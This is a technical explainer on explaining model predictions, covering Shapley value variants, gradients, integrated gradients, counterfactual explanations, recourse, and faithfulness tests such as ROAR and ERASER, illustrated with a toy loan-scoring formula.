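The two columns differ only where T is known and P is not. In the conditional version, a new account implies a missed payment, so learning T lowers the expected score just as learning P would. The score falls by 10 if T comes first, by 15 if T comes straight after I, and not at all if P is already known. T's Shapley value is therefore (1/3 × −10) + (1/6 × −15) = −5.8. P has the same value, and income has +11.7.

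The conditional version thus treats the account's age as half the reason for the low score, although that age is not in the formula.

### True to the model or true to the data?

Researchers have argued about the two versions since 2019. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with the conditional version but used independent replacement as an approximation because it was much easier to compute. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argued that SHAP should be defined with independent replacement instead.

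Their simplest example is a model that returns its first input and ignores its second, run on data where the two inputs are always equal. The conditional version still gives the second input some of the credit. This does not contradict the dummy axiom, which applies to v rather than to the model, but they think it is the wrong answer to the question people are asking.

Janzing and colleagues argue that an explanation of a model concerns the numbers entered into it, which cause the output however the quantities they represent are related in the outside world. To find the effect of one input, we should therefore set it by hand and let the others vary as they usually do, which is what independent replacement does. This doesn't require knowing whether old accounts lead to good payment records or the reverse.

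The opposing side objects to testing the model on imaginary people. Aas and colleagues warn that replacing inputs independently can give very wrong explanations when the inputs are correlated, even for a linear model. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, add that a complicated model has learned nothing about combinations of inputs that never occur, so its outputs for them may make no sense. The loan formula gives a sensible result for a new account with a perfect record, but a neural network trained on the same data might give an arbitrary one.

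They tested this on artificial data with 20 inputs. In ordinary cases all the inputs roughly agreed, but in the 1% of cases that were outliers the first five disagreed with the rest. A model identified every outlier correctly, so a correct explanation of an outlier should have given the five highest values to those five inputs. Explanations based on independent replacement failed this test in a quarter of cases when the data had very little noise, and in two thirds at the highest noise level. The conditional version made far fewer errors, but the researchers had generated the data and could sample from the true conditional distributions. An analyst with real data would have to estimate those distributions.

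In a second experiment, on discrimination, Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000, then adjusted it to reduce its dependence on sex. The adjusted network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of people. With independent replacement, the importance of sex fell to zero after the adjustment, while the conditional version gave similar explanations for both networks. Frye and colleagues take this as evidence that independent replacement can hide bias. A defender of the method could answer that the adjusted network did stop using the entry for sex and relied instead on inputs correlated with it.

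If the lender in the loan example used T instead of P in its formula, independent replacement would move the whole −12.5 from P to T. The conditional values would stay the same, because the two models give the same output for every applicant in the data. Each method therefore has a drawback. Conditional values cannot show an applicant which of the two inputs the lender's model uses, and independent replacement can produce different explanations for two models that give the same output for every real applicant.

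Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between independent and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose. They first fitted a logistic regression to loans from LendingClub, an online lender, and let hypothetical applicants replace their worst inputs with average values. Applicants who followed the independent version reduced their predicted risk of default much faster. The second test used real gene measurements from leukaemia patients but a simulated drug response, so the researchers knew which 40 of 1,000 genes determined it. The conditional version found more of the right genes, because it shared credit among correlated genes when the model had used only one of them.

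The loan result was nearly guaranteed, however, because in a linear model the independent version of an input's Shapley value equals the input's coefficient times its distance from the average. Setting the input to its average changes the prediction by exactly that amount. The gene result also depended on the model. Independent replacement handled the correlations better when Chen and colleagues used a regression that spreads weight across correlated genes.

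Still, their conclusion seems right for the lender. A refused applicant wants to know how the model treated the application, and independent replacement comes closer to showing this. An auditor looking for hidden links to a protected characteristic may learn more from conditional replacement, as long as nobody presents the result as proof that the model uses that characteristic.

Some researchers have tried to avoid the choice. Aas and colleagues propose adding up the values of closely related inputs, which would give P and T a joint value of −11.7. Others use knowledge of real-world causes. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) works out how changing one input would affect the others, and *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) describes a version of Shapley values that admits only sets of inputs consistent with the causal order. Both methods need a causal diagram, which a lender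 would have to draw up and defend.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

Developers can calculate how a neural network's output responds to a tiny change in each input. This rate of change is the gradient, and a saliency map displays its size for every input, usually the pixels of an image. The method requires access to the network's parameters and an output that changes smoothly, so it is unsuitable for decision trees, whose output stays flat and then jumps as an input changes.

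To apply it to the loan formula, we have to pretend that I and P can take any value between 0 and 1. Then:

- ∂f/∂I = 20 + 20P, which is 20 for the applicant
- ∂f/∂P = 10 + 20I, which is 30 for the applicant
- ∂f/∂T = 0

These gradients match LIME's figures for a very narrow neighbourhood, since both measure the slope right next to the case. A common variant multiplies each gradient by the value of the input. This gives I = 20 and P = 0, so the missed payment contributes nothing to the explanation, only because the lender recorded it as a 0. If the form had used 1 for "has missed payments", the variant would have given that input −30.

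Gradients can also miss an input whose effect has levelled off. Sarpong and Commey give the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). As x rises from 0 to 1, the output climbs from 0 to 0.993, but at x = 1 the curve is almost flat and the gradient is only 0.034. A saliency map would show x as hardly relevant, even though it is responsible for nearly the whole output.

Integrated gradients avoids this by starting from a baseline x′, a reference input, and adding up the gradients on the way to the actual case x. The attribution for input i is

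IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the case. In practice, software calculates the gradient at 20 to 300 points on the line, averages the gradients, and multiplies the average by how far the input moved. The attributions add up to the difference between the outputs for the baseline and the case. In the last example, x receives the full 0.993.

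The drawback is that someone has to choose the baseline. The next table shows the refused applicant's attributions with each kind of applicant in the lender's data as the baseline, leaving out T because its attribution is always zero.

| Baseline applicant | Baseline score | I | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steady income, missed payments (0, 0) | 40 | +20 | 0 |
| No steady income, clean record (0, 1) | 50 | +30 | −20 |
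| Steady income, missed payments (1, 0) | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Steady income, clean record (1, 1) | 90 | 0 | −30 |
| Average of the four | 60 | +12.5 | −12.5 |

If the baseline is (0, 0), the default in many software packages, the explanation is that a steady income added 20 points. This is true but doesn't help someone who has been refused a loan. If the baseline is (1, 1), the only kind of applicant the lender approves, the explanation is that the missed payments lowered the score by 30 points. Someone who asks "Why was I refused?" probably wants the second comparison.

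The last row equals the Shapley values under independent replacement. For this formula, they are an average of comparisons with all four kinds of applicant, including the three kinds the lender refuses.

The baseline matters just as much for images. The usual choice is an all-black picture, but a black pixel in the real picture then equals its baseline and gets no credit, even if it is part of a dark shape the network recognised. Sarpong and Commey call this zero baseline "almost always wrong" for images and prefer a blurred or average picture. They cite research in which switching from a zero baseline to an average one could reverse the sign of most attributions for the same prediction.

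### Computing cost

Saliency needs the least computation of these methods, because one forward and one backward pass through the network produce all the gradients. Integrated gradients repeats both passes at each point it samples on the line between the baseline and the input. LIME runs the model on every altered copy of the input. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies to explain a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 trees, which took less than three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction by an image network took about ten minutes.

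Exact Shapley values are far more expensive, because the number of sets doubles with every input. Three inputs make eight sets, 20 make about a million, and 30 make more than a billion. One shortcut is to average over a random sample of orders. Another is Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee derived by noticing that Shapley values also solve a weighted regression much like LIME's. Instead of giving most weight to copies near the applicant, it weights a set with |S| of the M inputs by

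(M − 1) / [ C(M, |S|) × |S| × (M − |S|) ]

where C(M, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. Individual sets with very few or nearly all of the inputs get the highest weights, so the software can sample mostly those and still come close to the exact answer.

TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values for tree-based models, including the boosted trees that many lenders would consider for tabular data. It follows the branches of each tree and tracks many sets of inputs at once, so its running time grows with T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves per tree and D the depth. For 500 trees with 16 leaves each and a depth of four, this product is 128,000, regardless of the number of inputs.

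Even exact Shapley values depend on the choice of v. TreeSHAP offers independent replacement and a "path-dependent" version, which uses the number of training cases that went down each branch. Frye and colleagues found that the path-dependent results were closer to those of independent replacement than to those of the conditional version, although the method sounds more like the latter. Aas and colleagues found that the path-dependent version could be highly inaccurate for correlated inputs.

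The true conditional version takes the most computation because it requires estimating, for every set of known inputs, how the missing inputs depend on them. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, used TabPFN, the pretrained model for tables, to make these estimates without training a new model for each set. TabPFN was the most accurate method in most of their comparisons. In the others, it was only slightly worse than the best method and ran in a fraction of the time. However, they used only datasets with few inputs so that they could go through every set.

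### Instability

Two very similar applicants can receive very different explanations, even if the model gives them the same score. Some of this is sampling noise, because LIME and Kernel SHAP pick their copies at random. A second run on the same applicant gives somewhat different numbers unless the analyst fixes the random seed. Using more copies reduces the noise.

The rest would remain even with unlimited computing power. Suppose a lender scores each household by the larger of its two incomes, in thousands. One couple earns 30.1 and 30.0, and another earns 30.0 and 30.1, so both score 30.1. The gradient gives all the credit to the first income for the first couple and to the second income for the second couple. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero does the same, because the larger income stays larger all along the straight line from the baseline. Shapley values from that baseline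 barely change, from 15.1 and 15.0 to 15.0 and 15.1.

Large networks contain many such switches. Sarpong and Commey describe research in which changes to images too small for a viewer to notice left the prediction almost the same but completely changed the saliency map. One remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the input. With enough noise, it would give each income in the household about half the credit. But the explanation then describes inputs near the case rather than the case itself, and somebody has to choose how much noise to add.

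Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, considers instability unavoidable when a simpler function approximates a complex one. He thinks an explanation that varies arbitrarily is worse than none for public institutions, which must treat similar cases consistently. That judgement is too strong for the household example, where the gradient faithfully describes a model that switches from one income to the other. But an applicant who compared letters with a neighbour could not know that the model works this way, and a lender could not easily defend the difference.

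### Which versions are in use

In *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, Gnasso (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP use independent replacement by default. Sarpong and Commey recommend that default for tabular data, and recommend also discussing the conditional version when inputs are closely related. For tabular models that aren't built from trees, they still consider LIME and Kernel SHAP competitive. For images, they list integrated gradients and Grad-CAM, which uses gradients from a late layer of the network to highlight broad regions.

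The conditional version has its own software, notably a package called shapr, and Olsen and Christensen describe this version as the standard one. Gnasso regards the dispute as unsettled and says that the two versions measure different things. Some researchers calculate both, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) does for four prediction tasks on US census data. In lending, Shanklin and colleagues examine a US bank's proposal to use a variant called B-Shap to choose the reasons given in its refusal notices.

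Most of this software reports a single number without a margin of error. Gnasso developed confidence intervals for one conditional measure of an input's importance across a whole dataset. In simulations with 500 cases, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 91% to 96% of the time. These intervals do not apply to explanations of individual decisions, such as the applicant's.

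For large language models, Sarpong and Commey consider attribution largely an open problem. Gradients take a lot of computing power at that size, and the same prompt can produce different answers. It is also unclear whether the inputs to score should be word fragments, sentences or whole documents.

Sarpong and Commey want researchers who use any of these methods to publish the settings along with the numbers, including the baseline, the way of filling in missing inputs and the number of samples. A lender could easily do the same. "Missed payments: −30 compared with an approved applicant" is only a few words longer than "Missed payments: −30", and it helps the applicant understand what the number means.

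## Saying what would have changed the decision

A refused applicant who reads "Missed payments: −30 compared with an approved applicant" still has to work out whether a clean record would have been enough. A counterfactual explanation gives a change in the inputs that would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed the idea in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, with EU data protection law in mind. In one of their examples, an applicant with an income of £30,000 would have got the loan with £45,000. The EU's highest court has since mentioned variations in a person's data as a way to explain a decision.

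The loan model is small enough to try the changes one by one:

| Change to the example applicant | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None (I = 1, P = 0, T = 0) | 60 | Refuse |
| Lose the steady income | 40 | Refuse |
| Clean payment record | 90 | Approve |
| Older account | 60 | Refuse |
| Clean record and older account | 90 | Approve |

The smallest change that works is the clean record, so the lender can write: "With no missed payments, you would have got this loan."

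### Searching for the smallest change

Real models have too many possible inputs to list, so software has to search. Wachter and colleagues look for the altered case x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's actual data, f(x′) is the model's score for the altered data, y′ is the score the applicant needs, and d measures how far x′ is from x. Unlike training, this search holds the model's parameters fixed and adjusts the data. The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises large changes. The software finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and repeats until the score is close enough to the target. The search can get stuck, so they ran it from several random starting points and kept the best result.

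This version uses gradients, so it needs a smooth model and access to its parameters. Other methods need only the model's outputs. Growing Spheres, for example, tries random points at increasing distances from the applicant until it finds one that the model would approve.

Anyone who can run the model can check a counterfactual, regardless of how the software found it, by entering the changed inputs and reading the score. A single run can't confirm a LIME coefficient or a Shapley value. A counterfactual is also short, and it doesn't require the applicant to understand the model or the lender to publish the model. But applicants usually can't run the model, so mainly the lender and its auditors can do the check.

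### What counts as small

The answer depends heavily on d. Counting changes is enough for three yes/no inputs, but there is no natural exchange rate between dollars of income and years in a job. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance between people's values for input k and the median value. A change therefore counts as small if the input varies a lot in the data. Adding up absolute differences, rather than squared ones, tends to concentrate the change in a few inputs.

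They tried several distances on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year results from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. For each student, they looked for the smallest change in these inputs that would have produced an average prediction. For a student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, plain squared distance produced a grade average of 8.4, which is impossible on the usual four-point scale. That distance counted a change of one grade point the same as a change of one exam point. The weighted formula kept the grade average at 2.7 and raised the exam score to 34.9.

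This exchange rate still comes from the lender's data, not the applicant's circumstances. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) imagine two lenders, one whose scaling equates a year in a job with $5,000 of income and one whose scaling equates it with $10,000. They could give the same person different explanations. The money, effort or time the applicant would need to make the change would be a better measure, but it varies from person to person and the lender rarely knows it.

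Methods also differ in how many inputs they change. On a dataset of radar signals, *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) reports about 2 changed inputs for DiCE, 14 for Growing Spheres and 30 for the method of Wachter and colleagues. Few people could use an explanation with 30 changes.

### Plausible, actionable and varied changes

Most later methods add constraints to the search, such as plausibility, which requires that the altered case could belong to a real person. In the loan example, T always equals P in the lender's records, so a method that offers only combinations found there would skip the one-change answer and propose a clean record and an older account together. The constraint avoids inputs unlike the training data, but here, as with conditional Shapley values, it brings an input that the model doesn't use into the explanation.

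Actionability rules out changes that the person can't make. When Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026) applied their method, *ElliCE*, to a German credit applicant, one of its suggestions was to change the applicant's age. Once they held age constant and limited the number of changes, it proposed a smaller loan over a shorter period. But a search limited to changeable inputs may find no counterfactual, as *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) points out.

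Diversity means offering several meaningfully different options, because the lender doesn't know which one suits the applicant. *DCFO* (2025), a method for explaining why a record is an outlier, accepts a further counterfactual only if it comes from a different region of the input space. Sometimes the options can't vary much. A loan applicant with neither a steady income nor a clean record scores 40, and fixing only one raises the score to 60 or 50, so every counterfactual has to include both.

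### From explanation to advice

"With no missed payments, you would have got this loan" explains the refusal, and it helps an applicant whose record contains a mistake. It is poor advice for somebody who did miss a payment, because they can't change that now. Researchers use the word recourse for actions a person can take to get a different decision.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) argue in *Algorithmic Recourse* that good advice requires a causal model, meaning an account of how a change in one part of a person's situation affects the others. Their example is an applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000. The lender approves anyone for whom

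salary + 5 × balance ≥ $225,000

This applicant reaches $200,000. An ordinary counterfactual search changes each input separately, so it returns either $5,000 more in the bank or a $25,000 raise. But suppose people save 30% of their salary. A $10,000 raise then also adds $3,000 to the balance, which brings the applicant to $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000. If effort is measured relative to how widely each input varies, this raise takes about half as much as saving the extra $5,000.

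Side effects can also make advice fail. If a lender tells someone to earn more, the obvious step is to take a better-paid job. Barocas and colleagues note that this resets the person's length of employment to zero, and if the model also uses that input, the lender may refuse them again. Waiting for a raise would improve both income and length of employment.

Karimi and colleagues tested the idea on German credit data. For a 32-year-old man who wanted to borrow $1,938, the ordinary advice was to wait six years, while the causal advice was to wait one year and borrow $800 less. Across 50 refused people, following the ordinary advice took on average 39% more effort than following the causal advice when the lender's model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree. These figures depend on their causal model being right and their formula measuring effort well.

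The true causal model is rarely known, and *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) warns that a wrong one can lead to advice that doesn't work. Wachter and colleagues left causes out because accurate causal models are hard to build and harder to explain to the public. That is reasonable for an explanation meant to help people spot errors in their data, but a lender that tells people what to do next has a harder task.

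### Advice that expires

Following advice takes time, and lenders regularly retrain their models. Suppose our applicant gets the missed payment removed from the record and reapplies while the account is still new. Meanwhile, the lender has refitted its formula and now uses the version with T in place of P. The applicant scores 60 again, and the lender refuses the loan.

In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) measured how often this happens. They trained five neural networks on each of four datasets and generated counterfactuals with two standard methods and six designed to be robust. They then tested each counterfactual on 200 altered versions of its network, covering eight kinds of change, such as new training data, a different random start or a different architecture. The table shows some of the results for FICO's home-equity data.

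| Method | Counterfactuals that still worked | Average size of change |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 52% | 0.44 |
| Nearest suitable past case | 83% | 0.86 |
| APΔS | 95% | 0.36 |
| BetaRCE | 98% | 0.92 |
| RobX, balanced setting | 100% | 0.96 |
| RobX, strict setting | 100% | 1.37 |

The figure was 52%, even though retraining on resampled data changed only about 5% of the networks' predictions, because a search for the smallest change stops just past the approval threshold, where a slight shift in the model can reverse the decision. RobX avoids this by moving further into the region where approval is stable, but the applicant then has to change more than twice as much. APΔS seems to avoid the trade-off here, but on breast-cancer data only 59% of its counterfactuals still worked. Its guarantee covers small changes to a network's parameters, and on that dataset its counterfactuals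 survived 94% of those changes but just 11% of retrainings from a new random start.

Turbal and colleagues aim for advice that holds for the whole Rashomon set, the models that predict about equally well. For a linear model with best-fitting parameters θ, they approximate the set by an ellipsoid around θ. The lowest score that any model in it gives to x′ is then

θᵀx′ − √(2ε x′ᵀH⁻¹x′)

where ε is the tolerance for belonging to the set, and the matrix H describes how quickly the training error grows as the parameters move away from θ. The search accepts x′ only if this worst-case score reaches the threshold. A larger ε means a larger deduction, and they prove that the applicant then has to make a larger change. In the loan example, a clean record together with an older account satisfies both versions of the formula, but it requires two changes instead of one.

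Their test on FICO data was stricter than the one above, since a counterfactual passed only if every model in a group of near-equals approved it. Counterfactuals from T:Rex, an existing successor to RobX, passed in 83% of cases when the group came from retraining with different random seeds. They passed in 1% when the group came from adding random noise to the network's weights, and in none when an algorithm altered the weights to produce models that disagreed. ElliCE's counterfactuals passed every time, but required changes 13% to 83% larger. RobX's near-perfect record in the earlier benchmark therefore doesn't guarantee that its counterfactuals would be approved by every equally good model.

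Advice can stop working even if the lender never changes its model. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (De Toni, Teso and colleagues, 2024) kept the model fixed and simulated trends in people's circumstances, such as those inflation might cause. The stronger the trend, the more often the advice had stopped working by the time people had acted on it. When the model also adapts to new data, most of the advice can stop working. On one artificial data stream, *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift* (2026) found that only 29% of initially robust counterfactuals still worked at the end for one type of model and 35% for another. Updating the advice as the data changed prevented most of these failures, which suggests that lenders could send applicants revised advice.

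Applicants can also invalidate the advice by following it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes an employer whose model favours programmers who are very active on the code-sharing site GitHub. If rejected candidates use tools that fake this activity, it stops indicating skill, and the next version of the model ignores it. A master's degree keeps its value because studying for it makes people better programmers. In a simulation based on real college-admission data, the researchers refitted a model on data in which a third came from people who had followed its advice. The acceptance rate for those people fell by nearly 80% under ordinary counterfactual advice and did not change when the advice targeted only real causes of success. The researchers had deliberately made the superficial change easier than the real one, so the 80% fall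 shows only how bad the problem can get.

One legal remedy, which Barocas and colleagues attribute to Wachter and colleagues, would be to treat the counterfactual as a promise. If applicants made the recommended change, the lender would have to approve them even if its model had since changed. This would move the risk from the applicant to the lender, which controls the retraining. A lender would probably want a time limit on the promise, and an applicant would benefit from knowing it.

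### Who chooses, and what stays hidden

A black box usually has many valid counterfactuals for the same person. In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023) ran several algorithms on one refused applicant from an Australian credit dataset. One changed only the entry for a bank account, another only the applicant's other investments, and a third all 14 inputs, including sex. Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024) studied the problem more widely in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, which Goethals and colleagues cite as evidence that a provider can often choose whether a particular input appears in the explanation. There is also no agreed standard for picking the best counterfactual. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) notes that, apart from the check that a counterfactual works, the usual measures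 of quality often conflict.

A lender can therefore choose the statement that suits it without lying. Some algorithms give different results on each run, so the lender could rerun one until it got a result it liked. Barocas and colleagues add that it could tell an applicant how to qualify for a high-interest loan without saying what a cheaper one would take. The lender could also hide discrimination. In the law-school experiment, the counterfactuals for black students included a change of race, which showed that the network used race. Those for white students, from the same network, mentioned only the exam score. So a counterfactual that leaves race out is no evidence that the model doesn't use race.

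Even an honest choice leaves out most of the model. Our applicant learns about the missed payment but not that the steady income also matters. Someone who clears the record and then gives up a steady job to freelance would score 50, less than before.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) concludes that no procedure can produce a single counterfactual that is enough to contest a decision, and proposes letting people query the model repeatedly with changes they choose. Our applicant could then learn how much income matters before resigning. But people may not know which changes to try, and repeated queries create a privacy risk. The queries also gradually reveal the model, and eight would reveal the whole loan formula. Barocas and colleagues expect companies to resist for that reason. A public agency that built its own model would have fewer trade secrets to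 protect, but might still worry about people gaming the system.

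## Testing whether an explanation matches the model

Anyone who can run the loan model can recover its whole formula with eight queries and check an explanation against it. Nobody can try every input on a large model, so researchers rely on partial tests. In most of these, they change the input or the model, then compare the result with what should happen if the explanation is right.

### Changing the inputs

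The most direct test is to change one input and run the model again. If the example applicant's account were more than two years old (T = 1 instead of 0), the score would still be 60. Conditional Shapley values gave T a contribution of −5.8 points, so they fail this test as a description of what the model uses. The explanation "the account is too new" fails for the same reason. Shapley values with independent replacement pass because they gave T a contribution of zero.

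The same test works on large networks. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) describes a 2021 experiment in which DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks to detect a respiratory infection from chest X-rays. Saliency maps highlighted the markers that distinguish the body's left side from its right. To check the maps, the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. This changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size, so the networks were using the markers.

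Changing one input at a time can miss reasons that overlap. If a model rejects anyone without both a steady income and a clean record, an applicant with neither is still rejected when only one of these is changed, so someone who looked only at the decision would conclude that neither input mattered.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, turned the idea into a score that can cover many changes at once. For an explanation φ that gives each input j a number φⱼ, the infidelity is

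INFD = E[ ( Σⱼ φⱼdⱼ − (f(x) − f(x − d)) )² ]

Here d is a random change that turns the input x into x − d. The sum is the difference in output that the explanation predicts, and f(x) − f(x − d) is the actual difference. The measure is the average squared error between the two, so zero is best. The next table applies this measure to three explanations of the example applicant's score, with three ways of choosing d.

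| Explanation (I, P, T) | One answer changed | Any answers changed | Only combinations in the lender's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very narrow LIME (20, 30, 0) | 0 | 114 | 133 |
| Very wide LIME (30, 20, 0) | 67 | 57 | 67 |
| Account age blamed instead of payments (20, 0, 30) | 600 | 457 | 133 |

The narrow explanation scores better if we change one answer at a time, but the wide one does if we try every combination. Yeh and colleagues prove a similar general result, that gradients and Shapley values each minimise infidelity for a suitable choice of input changes. A good score may therefore show only that the test and the explanation method rely on the same kind of changes.

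The last column is more worrying because it shows that the false explanation does exactly as well as the narrow LIME explanation if we test only with applicants like those in the lender's records, for whom T and P always change together. To tell the two explanations apart, we need the kind of imaginary applicant that supporters of conditional Shapley values object to.

Yeh and colleagues also measure how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. An explanation that gives everybody the same numbers gets the best possible score on this measure, so stability alone is not evidence of faithfulness.

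### Keeping or deleting the important inputs

For text, an explanation is often a rationale, meaning a selection of words that supposedly led to the answer. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for such explanations, proposed two tests. If R is the rationale and s is the model's probability for its original answer, then

Sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

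If the model relied on the words in R, keeping only those words should hardly change the probability, so a low sufficiency score is good. Deleting them should lower the probability a lot, so a high comprehensiveness score is good.

We can adapt both tests to the loan model. We "delete" an answer by replacing it with the answer of an approved applicant (1, 1, 1), and we measure the strength of a refusal by how many points the score is below 90. The example applicant is 30 points below.

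| Rationale | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment (P) | 0 | 30 |
| New account (T) | 30 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 30 |

The tests correctly separate P from T, but the third rationale scores perfectly although half of it is irrelevant. Adding irrelevant words doesn't lower the score, so a rationale that contained the whole application would also score perfectly. DeYoung and colleagues limit this by fixing the length. They either take as many words as people marked on average, or average the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

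They used the second approach on a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative, and also compared each method's choices with the passages people had marked as evidence.

| Method | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

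Attention gave the most plausible explanations, meaning those closest to the human choices, but LIME did best on both faithfulness tests. LIME may have had an advantage because, like those tests, it removes words and checks how the output changes.

A bigger problem is that deletion produces inputs unlike anything in the training data. If half the words in a review are missing, the model may lose confidence because of the gaps rather than the loss of those particular words. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs with an average colour, and a network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network that they trained on photographs with the same damage reached 63.53%. Most of the information was still there, but the first network had not been trained on such pictures.

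Changes in sufficiency scores are hard to interpret. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) adds a penalty against stereotyping to a model that classifies cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Sufficiency got worse in all five training runs, while accuracy stayed the same and demographic disparities did not shrink. The sufficiency score doesn't show whether the new model relies on more words than the old one or just copes less well with text that has most of its words missing.

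### Removing inputs and retraining

Hooker and colleagues' answer to the problem of unnatural inputs is a test called ROAR, short for remove and retrain:

1. Compute the explanation for every image in the training and test data.
2. Replace the most important pixels, say the top 10%, with an average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and repeat with other percentages.

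A better explanation should make accuracy fall faster as the pixels it ranks highest are removed. On three photo datasets, gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network) did no better than choosing pixels at random. Two methods that combine explanations of many noisy copies of an image did far better. One averages the squares of these explanations and the other takes their variance.

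ROAR's weakness is that it tests a different model from the one that produced the explanations. Suppose we delete P from the lender's records and fit a new model to the decisions. The new model will use T instead and still get every decision right, so P looks unimportant, even though P can move the example applicant's score by 30 points. Accuracy falls from 100% to 75% only when we delete both inputs. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem with redundant inputs and test at several levels of deletion so that a sudden drop in accuracy can reveal it.

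Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that blurring an explanation usually improves its remove-and-retrain result. One kind of blurring did so in 74 of 81 comparisons and another in 76. Blurring uses no information about the model, so a blurred explanation cannot contain more information about the model than the original did. Blurring probably improves the result because it joins scattered pixels into patches, and removing a patch damages a picture more than removing scattered pixels. Models retrained on bird photographs with a random half of the pixels deleted reached 71% accuracy, compared with 28% when the deleted half was a single random rectangle.

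### Randomising the model's weights

Some early saliency methods depended very little on the network they were supposed to explain. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed a simple test for this. They replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, in some runs layer by layer until none remained, and recomputed the saliency map. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that stays the same cannot show what the trained network learned. In a second test, they retrained the network on data with shuffled labels.

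Plain gradients pass the test easily on a linear model. If f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the explanation. But *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that guided backpropagation and a related method, Guided Grad-CAM, barely responded to changes in the weights, even though they had done well on other measures.

An explanation must pass this test, but passing does not prove that it matches the model. Conditional Shapley values for the loan applicant pass because they change when the formula's coefficients change, yet they credit T with an effect it does not have.

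Failing a sanity check is not always conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the result depends on the data. Guided backpropagation passed when the images were built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. If a picture contains only one object, maps from a trained network and a random one might look alike because there is nothing else to highlight. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) points out that the result also depends on how the weights are randomised.

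### Planting a known cause

Researchers can also create data where they know what determines the label, as with those images with several objects, and check whether the explanation identifies it. This gives them something close to an answer key, which the other tests lack.

Hooker and colleagues tested ROAR itself on data they had generated so that only four of the 16 inputs carried information about the label. They deleted the inputs in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 useless ones. Accuracy soon dropped when they did not retrain the model, which made this ranking look good, but with retraining, accuracy held up until all 12 were gone.

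But the answer key describes the data, and the model may work differently. All 16 inputs also contained a shared source of noise. A model could use the 12 "useless" inputs to estimate that noise and subtract it from the other four, and the fitted regression probably did. The early drop in accuracy may therefore have correctly shown that the model relied on those 12 inputs. Researchers can check that a model uses the planted cause by changing it and confirming that the output responds, or they can write the model themselves, as with the loan formula. It remains uncertain whether a method that finds a simple planted cause will also find a subtle natural one.

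### When explanation methods disagree

People who use these methods often cannot tell which explanation to believe. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had come across methods that gave conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

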